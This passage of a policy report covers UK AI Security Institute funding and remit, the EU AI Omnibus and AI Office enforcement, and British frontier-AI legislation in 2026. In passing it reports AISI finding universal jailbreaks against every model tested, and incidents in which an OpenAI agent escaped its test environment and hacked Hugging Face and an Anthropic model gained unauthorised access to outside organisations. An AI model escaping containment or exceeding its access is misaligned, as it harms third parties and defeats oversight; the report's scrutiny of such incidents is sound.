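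The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory to detect biological threats. Cyber defence gets £154 million: £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents, and £24 million to protect hospitals, schools and other public services. The remaining £40 million pays for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. At most £160 million therefore goes to bodies that work on loss of control, and AISI will spend some of its share on misuse.

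The £40 million unit is small, but its name shows a change in how the government uses the word "security". In February 2025 the government's press release on security mentioned only people who misuse AI. By autumn 2026 the word in a government title could mean protection from the AI system itself.

DSIT has also funded the competing priority of supporting British AI companies. It launched its Sovereign AI Unit to back them in November 2025 with up to £500 million, and the 2026 Budget added £60 million to the associated fund. AISI's latest increase is twice that £60 million, so at least this time Healey put more new money into studying the risks of AI than into the fund for British AI companies.

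AISI has less standing within its own department. DSIT's risk register for March 2026 listed ten principal risks, from the collapse of a university to failures in public digital services, none of them about dangerous AI. DSIT reports on AISI under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only indicator of progress is the proportion of adults who have seen potentially harmful material online. A risk register mainly covers threats to a department's own plans, so the omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that AISI's warnings had not yet changed how senior officials outside the institute measured success.

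### The critics of the renaming

Some critics objected to the loss of work on social harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to consider bias and discrimination a priority, and that its narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He also doubted that anyone else had a plan to deal with them.

Kyle replied that the institute had never focused on such matters, which is only partly true. According to Meyer, the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had asked it to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and it had invited grant applications on these subjects. But the institute seems to have produced less work on bias than its remit would suggest. Judging by titles and summaries, no post on AISI's blog, before or after February 2025, is mainly about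 bias or discrimination.

Other social research continued under the new name. AISI published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI models persuade people. It has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they admit to being AI when asked, and how much they raise productivity at work. Birtwistle's question about a plan was still a good one. The Fairness Innovation Challenge usefully supports people who develop remedies for bias, but Kyle did not say that it would test the most capable models for discrimination.

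Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. She argued that these models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from their training. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate such risks. But she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give military systems official approval before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation that was "insulated from industry partnerships".

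Kyle's letter answers part of this. He described the defence laboratory's role as helping to assess the scientific capabilities of models that have both civil and military uses, which involves testing the models but does not commit the armed forces to using them. He gave no comparable answer on independence. The government signed its agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, and it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to support the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. So far these ties have not stopped AISI from publishing unflattering posts about both companies' models, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, within weeks of that offer. Khlaaf's concern is more serious for military evaluations, because the public may never see the results.

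### Presentation and substance

The apparent retreat from loss of control was almost entirely a matter of presentation. Kyle left the subject out of his press release and put it back ten days later, and AISI's research on it grew. DSIT still uses the word "safety", describing AISI in its annual report as the leading government capability "dedicated to AI safety and security research". Kyle's public statements don't make clear whether he wanted a name that would cause less trouble in Washington, as Meyer suspected, or one that sounded more serious to defence officials in Munich.

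The institute did change in some ways. Bias is no longer in its remit, although removing it had little effect on the research. The criminal misuse team exists, and AISI has published three posts in 20 months, on future crimes, on child abuse images and on fraud and cybercrime. That is not many, but police work can rarely be described in blog posts. The links with the security agencies also deepened, and Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In his review of 2025, he contradicted Kyle's promise that the work would not change, writing that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

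AISI also tests safeguards against misuse by looking for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time its specialists needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A developer that held back a model because of such a weakness would be acting on the kind of evidence AISI was set up to provide.

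### Access depends on the companies

The institute's main weakness predates its renaming. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, and that only new legislation could change that. The companies have mostly cooperated, and by March 2026 AISI had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

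That cooperation was interrupted for 17 days in September 2026. The White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. British officials had spent three years building relationships with these companies, but the episode showed that a developer's goodwill is not enough if its own government objects.

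AISI can publish results, advise ministers and help a company fix a fault, but it is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee recommended closing these gaps. At the end of November, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the government their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

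Voluntary access is a smaller problem in a halt than in a rushed release. A developer that wants people to believe its reasons for stopping would probably be glad to show AISI the evidence, while one hurrying to market may not be. The developer would still choose what to show, however, and might withhold contrary results. In a release hold, AISI could test the finished model much as it tests any other. In a training halt, the dangerous model does not yet exist, so AISI would have to judge a forecast using tests of earlier models, the company's internal research and AISI's own work on oversight.

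## How the EU delayed and simplified the AI Act

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. It can demand documents from the few companies that develop frontier models, test those models and, in a serious case, require a developer to withdraw one from the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the AI Omnibus had come into force and given the many companies that sell or use high-risk systems more time to comply with the strict rules on them.

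### The pressure for delay

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case for lighter rules. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which von der Leyen had commissioned, he blamed part of Europe's weakness in technology on regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and warned that the AI Act overlapped with data protection law. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's rules on high-risk systems until officials better understood their drawbacks, but he did not ask for a pause in its rules on general-purpose models.

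In an early concession, the Commission announced in the week of the Paris summit that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the victim's loss. Victims can still use the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. But the withdrawal removed a modest financial reason for developers to be careful.

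In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months.

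The best practical argument for delay was that the technical standards did not exist yet. The Act sets broad requirements, for instance that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and standards bodies turn these into specifications that an engineer can check. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing national supervisors. In the final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU gave these two delays as their reason for moving the dates.

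American officials objected to the rules as well. After Vance's speech in Paris, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This pressure may have affected the Commission's timing, but it explains little of what the EU changed. The EU left alone the rules that matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and many of the companies that gained time are European manufacturers and software firms.

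### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. The Council of the EU counts ten such simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defence, so the AI Act was not singled out.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to delay the high-risk rules to "as late as December 2027", depending on when the standards were ready. Parliament adopted a position in favour of fixed dates on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The fixed dates Parliament secured make planning easier, but they guarantee companies the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

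The rules for products were harder to settle. The Act covers AI inside machines, medical devices and other goods that already have their own EU safety laws, and Parliament wanted lighter AI duties for them. Negotiators had expected to finish in late April but could not agree on how to treat these product laws, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Parliament and the Cypriot presidency of the Council reached a compromise on 7 May. They moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law. Medical devices and most other disputed products stayed in the main regime, where the Commission may limit an AI duty only if product law already protects people at least as well.

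The deal also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In January the Commission had opened a formal investigation into the social network X under a different law, after manipulated sexual images appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

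Two parliamentary committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. Support was weaker in the full European Parliament, which passed the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The share of participating members in favour had fallen from 89 per cent in March to 65 per cent, and nearly all the lost support turned into abstentions. The totals do not show whether those members thought the deal weakened the Act too much or too little.

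National governments adopted the text on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it came into force on 27 July. If the legislators had taken a week longer, the high-risk rules would have begun to apply without the standards.

### What moved and what changed

| Duty or power | Old date | New date | Did the substance change? |
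|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Slightly: simpler paperwork for smaller companies |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Partly: a narrower definition of "safety component", and possible relief from overlapping duties |
| High-risk rules for AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Yes: the requirements move into machinery law |
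| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | No |
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes: weaker |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Slightly: the AI Office may add one for the whole EU |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |
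| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | No |
| Duties on models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | No |
| Commission's powers over model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | No |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes: wider |

The EU slightly weakened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to "support the development" of that understanding, and the legislators added that no company has to guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission had wanted to go further and replace the duty with encouragement from public authorities.

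The new ban prohibits companies from selling a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also prohibits them from selling a general image generator without adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it. Developers may still build models with the underlying technical ability, but in practice a company that has finished an image model without working safeguards must legally keep it off the EU market.

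The changes also widened the AI Office's authority. It already had some authority over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. It now has sole authority over most of these products, including those built on a sister company's model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including the police, border control and banking. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The AI Office therefore mainly supervises Mistral's own assistant, and French regulators have less say over it than over an app that another company builds on Mistral's models.

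### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose a small European company sells software that ranks job applications. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. It would have needed a risk management system, bias checks on its training data, technical documentation, activity logs and a way for people to oversee the rankings. Employers using the software would have had to inform applicants. These requirements now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later. Other rules still apply in the meantime, including data protection law, discrimination law and the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

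The company may gain much more than a sixteen-month delay, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU clarified that one lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same type and model. If the company launches its tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption was in the original Act, but the later deadline extends it to products launched in the additional sixteen months. Many tools will probably lose the exemption in time because companies update software often, but the exemption does give companies a reason to avoid large improvements.

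A developer that trains a new frontier model gets no comparable delay. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 calculations, which leading models now exceed. Once the developer knows a model will pass this threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The AI Office may therefore know about a large training run well before release, and could already have records of a model when its developer halts training.

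The developer must also write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the model poses systemic risk, the developer must further test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Omnibus changed none of these duties.

The Omnibus gave the developer two small concessions. If the developer already had image, text or audio generators on sale in August 2026, it had four extra months, until 2 December, to mark their output as artificial. The legislators also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and make it generally valid across the EU, so a developer that dislikes the current code faces less risk that officials will impose it. But the developer also has to comply with the new ban and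 deal with a stronger AI Office, so the Omnibus probably made its position slightly worse.

### When the Code of Practice requires a developer to hold back

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks without specifying how low the risks must be. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a procedure to follow. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk, and it includes conditions under which a signatory must hold a model back.

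For each of the Code's four risks, a signatory describes levels of danger, usually by what a model can do, and explains which levels it would accept. It then tests the model and allows a safety margin, since tests may miss some of the model's abilities and safeguards may fail. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can go ahead. If it does not, or if it expects the risk to become unacceptable soon, it must keep the model off the market, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall it, depending on the case. Before going any further, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

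The condition covers a model's development as well as its sale and use, so a signatory that found an unacceptable risk halfway through training would have to pause training until it had reduced the risk. This is stricter than Google's framework, which allows development to continue. But like the Seoul commitments, the Code never requires a full halt.

The Code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company that wants to release its model can set a generous limit. It improves on the Seoul commitments because signatories must send the AI Office their reasoning, normally before release, in frameworks and model reports. They must also report serious incidents within days, for example within five days if a model's weights are exfiltrated.

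More than two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission, most developers with models in the highest category have signed the Code and are putting it into practice. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them.

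The Code is not law, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. A signatory that released a model after finding the risk unacceptable would therefore not be fined for breaking the Code itself. But it would have given the AI Office written evidence that it had breached the Act by failing to reduce a systemic risk.

### The Commission's powers and their first uses

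The Commission can take increasingly severe steps against a model's developer. It can request documents and information, and can fine a developer just for refusing, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the answers are inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk, it can obtain access to the model and evaluate it. It can then demand changes, including measures to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about one. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

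The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than $10 billion. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

The Commission can use any of these powers to stop a model, but the Act does not let it order a developer to train a model or put one on sale. Halting therefore breaks no rule, although the developer keeps its duties for the models it has already released.

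The European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice", and the AI Office had been holding such dialogues for a year before its powers began. But the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after gaining those powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

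Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* revealed these requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, would not name the recipients. The questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, and what access they give outside testers. The Commission also asked how developers respond to the testers' recommendations and monitor their models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Euractiv asked Google and Mistral, among others, whether they had received a request, and neither had replied by publication.

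On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital describes these requests as a separate set about copyright, so the figure overstates the attention to safety.

Ten days later Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause in 2025, told developers that it was "high time" to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), who quotes him in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

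In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer under the Act, or restricted or recalled a model.

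Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that arise from development. The Commission has the better argument when the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on sale in Europe. Its case is weaker when the model exists only inside a laboratory. A training halt may well concern a model of that kind, so the AI Office's right to examine the developer's reasons would be uncertain.

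Staffing also limits the AI Office. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026, according to Agence Europe. That is well under half the size of AISI's technical staff. Lawfare reported that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires that the Office have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement.

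### Deregulation or delay

The two members who steered the Omnibus through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said Parliament had created legal certainty by extending some deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament. Critics thought the Omnibus did damage beyond the delays. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, titled its response "Final AI omnibus text dilutes fundamental rights protections", according to HaystackID.

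McNamara's description fits most of the text. The high-risk category and its main requirements survive, and the new dates are fixed. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is nearly right to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back. The exception is the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025 and is now weaker.

The critics are right that the legislators did more than delay the Act. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts unless its failure could endanger people. They also moved machinery to another law whose AI requirements do not exist yet. The exemption for products already on sale makes part of the delay permanent. The delay itself also does harm, because rules that begin in December 2027 will not help a job applicant whom biased software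 rejects earlier that year.

The Omnibus mostly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, with some real deregulation, but it neither delayed nor loosened the rules for frontier models. Britain made a similar choice when it dropped bias from AISI's remit and kept loss of control. Both governments gave way first on social harm. The frontier-model rules may have survived partly because they were harder to delay, so their survival is limited evidence of the EU's conviction. They were already in force, the largest developers had signed a code explaining how to follow them, and missing standards gave nobody a reason to postpone them.

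The summer's incidents have also made them harder to weaken. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement. The high-risk rules are more vulnerable to another delay. The legislators asked the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time to prevent one, but the Commission does not control how fast the standards bodies work. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies could repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026.

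## British law and ministers' statements on frontier AI

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models before it won the general election of July 2024. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. Its main legislative step on frontier models was a clause in a cyber security bill still before Parliament, although the prime minister was by then warning that people might lose control of AI.

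### The postponed AI bill

The previous Conservative government left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields and relied on frontier developers to cooperate voluntarily. Labour's manifesto went further, but its first King's Speech, in July 2024, was more cautious. Ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but their list of bills for the session did not include one on AI. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding.

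Ministers then postponed the bill twice in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that it would not appear before the summer, because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that new rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In the same month Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and renamed AISI. In June the Guardian reported a further delay, to the next session of Parliament, because Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over the use of copyrighted work to train models. A broader bill takes longer to write and attracts more opposition, so this plan also delayed rules on dangerous models.

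Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was still putting growth first that December. In a Commons debate on AI safety, he said that science, technology and AI would lead the country's future and its prosperity, then listed new "AI growth zones" in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *ai safety* (2025). Early in 2026, just back from India, he repeated Donelan's and Kyle's argument about trust to a parliamentary committee and complained that people too often saw innovation and safety as a trade-off, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

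Some peers argued that strict rules could be a competitive advantage. The peer who opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI in January 2026 compared AI with human embryology (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into that field in the 1980s, and the regulation that followed settled public concern and helped British research and fertility care to flourish. The comparison is imperfect because British embryologists did not have to match the pace of rivals in California. When the Lords debated AI regulation again in June, Lord Holmes wanted a law covering every sector, and another speaker proposed a cross-party committee of both Houses to examine legislation before ministers introduced it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

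### Narayan's case against a bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. Her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also questioned the appointment of Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, to a lobbying role at Anthropic while he continued to chair ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. The appointment is relevant to a halt because ministers would need advice on the developer's reasons from people with no stake in the company or its rivals.

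Several groups called for a law that month. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined discrimination, privacy and people's difficulty in getting a remedy when AI harms them. The committee wanted a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A group of peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

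At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued against legislating because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

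Lawyers Breese consulted were not convinced. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer needs a licence to train on other people's work, but one that trains without a licence usually faces a civil claim from the owners, not a prohibition. The courts have barely tested such claims. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

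That case also shows the larger problem with Narayan's argument. A company can design a model in London and train it on computers abroad, so Google DeepMind could develop a dangerous model without breaking the rule he described. Copyright law also does not depend on how dangerous a model is, so it would allow a fully licensed model that nobody could control and might prevent a harmless one.

### "Do not release the system"

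Narayan sounded quite different in his 12 October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", called public safety a "non-negotiable priority", and said he wanted machines that left humans in charge. Days after presenting superintelligence as practically forbidden in Britain, he also said the country was entering "the age of super intelligence".

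Narayan began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament then created the inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI as one. The comparison supports his own policy less than he implied, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

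His clearest message to developers is in the Cabinet Office's press release for the speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He told them to listen to their scientists' warnings and investigate unexpected behaviour, and added, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

This appeal is the closest a British minister came in 2026 to asking for a halt, and a developer that withheld a finished model could quote it. Narayan asked only for a hold on release, which is less than Britain had obtained on paper at Seoul in 2024, when the companies promised not to develop a model at all in extreme cases. He set no threshold or penalty. Twelve days earlier, Google had done roughly what he asked by withholding Gemini 4 Argon, although it was worried about hackers, not about a model that would disobey it.

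The rest of the press release deals mostly with defence against attacks. Two pilot projects had used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers wanted to extend them. Narayan said he wanted Britain to be "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI. But AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working on how to respond if AI agents caused a serious incident, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Ministers would consider ways to report near misses and "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber Bill) to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.

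### The Cyber Bill's AI clause

The Cyber Bill updates Britain's security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it also covers "critical suppliers", companies that the authorities designate because essential services depend on them. Companies under the rules must report serious attacks within 24 hours.

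On 19 October, a week after the speech, ministers tabled an amendment on AI. Its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article on the website UnHerd, describes a much broader power. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to run its own tests. A developer that refused could face sanctions. The power could also cover open-weight models, so a company such as Mistral might come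 under British supervision because a British water company had downloaded its model.

The two descriptions are compatible, because the amendment gives ministers wide discretion for a fairly narrow stated purpose. Much of its effect, including the size of the penalties, therefore depends on the regulations. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Bill set maximum fines for ordinary breaches at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the regulations use the same scale for AI developers, Alphabet's maximum fine would be higher than under the AI Act.

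The clause's main limit is its link to essential services. The government could apply it to the developer of a model that runs in a hospital, but a new model used only inside a laboratory has no such customer. On Smith's account, it is therefore hard to see how the clause would cover the model involved in a training halt, unless ministers could apply it through the developer's older products. Powers to inspect and test a model would also not allow the government to take it off the market.

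The Cyber Bill would separately let ministers give directions. In August the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, tabled wording that described these powers as being for circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers might use a direction to make an electricity company stop relying on a dangerous model. That would protect the company's customers but would not prevent the developer from supplying the model elsewhere.

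Smith's strongest objection is about scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated the Cyber Bill in June, when their proposals included a review of the security risks from foreign state ownership. Peers were examining the bill in committee in late August, but neither they nor the MPs had the AI clause to consider. Only a week before tabling the clause, the Cabinet Office had promised to work out the details with parliamentarians.

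Ministers can fairly answer that they had to act quickly after the summer's incidents and that they will consult later. But Parliament usually cannot amend secondary legislation and very rarely rejects it, so later consultation is a poor substitute for debating the clause itself. The objection is to how the government is taking the power, so someone who wanted much stronger AI laws could equally make it.

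Smith also worries that Britain will lose access to the best models if it regulates. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The comparison suggests that stricter rules do delay or prevent some releases. But Britain had no law on frontier models when developers held back that 7 per cent, so they must have had other reasons for at least part of it. Smith also writes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, which is true only if Google DeepMind, which has its laboratory in London, counts as American because of its ownership.

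The Cyber Bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government "will pass" it. The office also said the government would table another amendment, and promised a review of whether government services should come under the new rules too.

### The committee's ten gaps

The most detailed proposals for frontier AI came from the House of Commons. On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry, described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. The chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies must not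 have the freedom to "unleash dangers they cannot control".

Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party, so opponents of regulation cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the right-hand column of the table shows how closing each one could affect a halt.

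| Gap the committee identified | Possible effect on a halt if Parliament closed it |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | A developer could cite an official limit as well as its own |
| No legal right of access to models | AISI could examine the evidence without the developer's consent |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outside experts could confirm or dispute the developer's reasons |
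| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | The law could require a training halt |
| No safety evidence required before release | A developer might have to hold a model until it had the evidence |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Ministers might learn of the problem before the halt |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers could make less careful rivals hold back too |
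| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | An open-weight developer would face stricter checks before publication |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Developers would have a stronger financial reason to stop |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees could more safely contradict the company's account |

The committee argues for a power to stop models because AISI may conclude that a model is dangerous while its developer considers it safe, and under a voluntary system the developer's view prevails. It thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers. Without the power to act on AISI's findings, ministers would be responsible for the public's safety but could do little about a dangerous release.

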